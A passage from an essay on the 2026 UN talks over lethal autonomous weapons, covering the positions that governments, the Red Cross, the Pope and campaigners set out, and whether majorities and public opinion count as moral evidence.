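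Such a resolution is not binding. The next step was up to the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty behind the Geneva talks. They held a review conference in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations. The convention works by consensus, so any party can block a decision. Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

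The conference agreed on a compromise on its last day. A group of government experts will "elaborate" an instrument during 2027 and 2028, and then recommend what legal form it should take. Anews reports that the experts had already agreed on elements of a possible instrument before the conference, but had not decided whether it would be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the United Nations' disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible.

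The 163 votes are weak evidence of how many governments believe that only a human may decide to kill. A government may want rules because it fears civilian deaths, or because its rivals have the weapons and it does not. Governments that have the technology also have an interest in avoiding such rules.

### The reasons governments and institutions give

United Nations officials object to autonomous weapons both in principle and because of their likely effects. António Guterres, the secretary-general, called them "morally repugnant" in 2018. In August 2026 he and Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, warned that the world was close to crossing "a moral red line: the autonomous targeting of humans by machines". *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks* (Silverman, 2026) quotes their joint statement, which also warns of greater harm to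 civilians and of weapons that make war easier to wage. The moral objection would hold even if machines made no mistakes, but the other warnings depend on what the weapons do. Volker Türk, the United Nations' human rights chief, said that a machine should never have the power to decide whether a person lives or dies, and his office questioned whether machines could make the assessments that the law requires.

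According to Anews, the Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. The first ban is about reliability, and better engineering could make it unnecessary. The second resembles a requirement for a human decision but is narrower. A weapon that targets tanks also kills their crews without anyone deciding to kill them, yet the Red Cross would only restrict it. Similarly, the treaty banning anti-personnel mines doesn't cover anti-vehicle mines, which also kill people.

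Pope Leo XIV, whose encyclical had already rejected entrusting lethal decisions to machines, urged the states meeting in Geneva to move towards a ban. On 30 October he said that decisions about life and the use of force must remain under "effective, informed, and responsible human oversight". This wording is weaker than the encyclical's, because a person can oversee a machine that makes the decisions. He also preferred a reliable system to a powerful one whose consequences nobody could foresee or control. He called machines "tools, not persons" and worried that treating them otherwise would obscure human responsibility, a concern that, unlike the one about reliability, no improvement in performance would answer.

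The United States argued almost entirely about law and results. In a paper for the conference, it proposed five more years of expert work towards a non-binding instrument, which states could adopt sooner and update more easily. It maintained that existing law covers autonomous weapons, and that nobody has shown them to be inherently indiscriminate or excessively harmful. It added that autonomous functions, used properly, can help armies follow the law and reduce the danger to civilians. Arkin makes the same argument. If it is true, it answers the complaint that machines will hit the wrong people, but it does not address the moral red line.

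Campaigners have done little to clarify the disagreement. Before the conference, Human Rights Watch (2026), together with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, listed unlawful killings, indiscriminate attacks, algorithmic bias and a loss of accountability among the dangers, and mentioned dignity only in a closing remark. Rosert and Sauer wanted campaigners to lead with dignity, whereas Rosendorf and colleagues recommend combining moral arguments with warnings about accidents, since each persuades different people. The combination may well be politically effective, but governments that sign the same text for different reasons may disagree if the machines improve.

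### Whether a majority can be evidence

A majority's opinion is sometimes better evidence than any one member's, as the French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785. If 101 people answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each has a 55 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 84 per cent of the time. If each has only a 45 per cent chance, the majority will be wrong just as often. Nobody knows which figure is closer for moral questions about machines, and people who have seen the same films do not judge independently. Even nearly unanimous moral views can be wrong, as those of Huckleberry Finn's neighbours were about slavery.

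People's judgements are better evidence when they understand the case and have set aside distractions, so the answers of those who knew that both drones were equally accurate are better evidence than the 61 per cent in the opinion polls. These answers give some support to the claim that a human decision matters in itself. They give much less support to an absolute requirement, which most of the same public would give up for a modest gain in accuracy. However, the respondents answered a short online questionnaire without hearing the arguments on either side, which might have changed their minds.

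Public opinion can matter even if it isn't evidence of a moral truth. If Sparrow is right that custom determines what counts as an insult, then killing by robot is disrespectful partly because most people see it that way. A democracy may also refuse to fight in a way its citizens find repugnant, whether or not they can justify the feeling.

Both reasons raise the question of whose opinion should count. None of these surveys included Ukraine, Sudan or Gaza, so they can't show whether people who live under attack care more than anyone else about being killed by mistake, or object most strongly to a machine deciding whom to kill.
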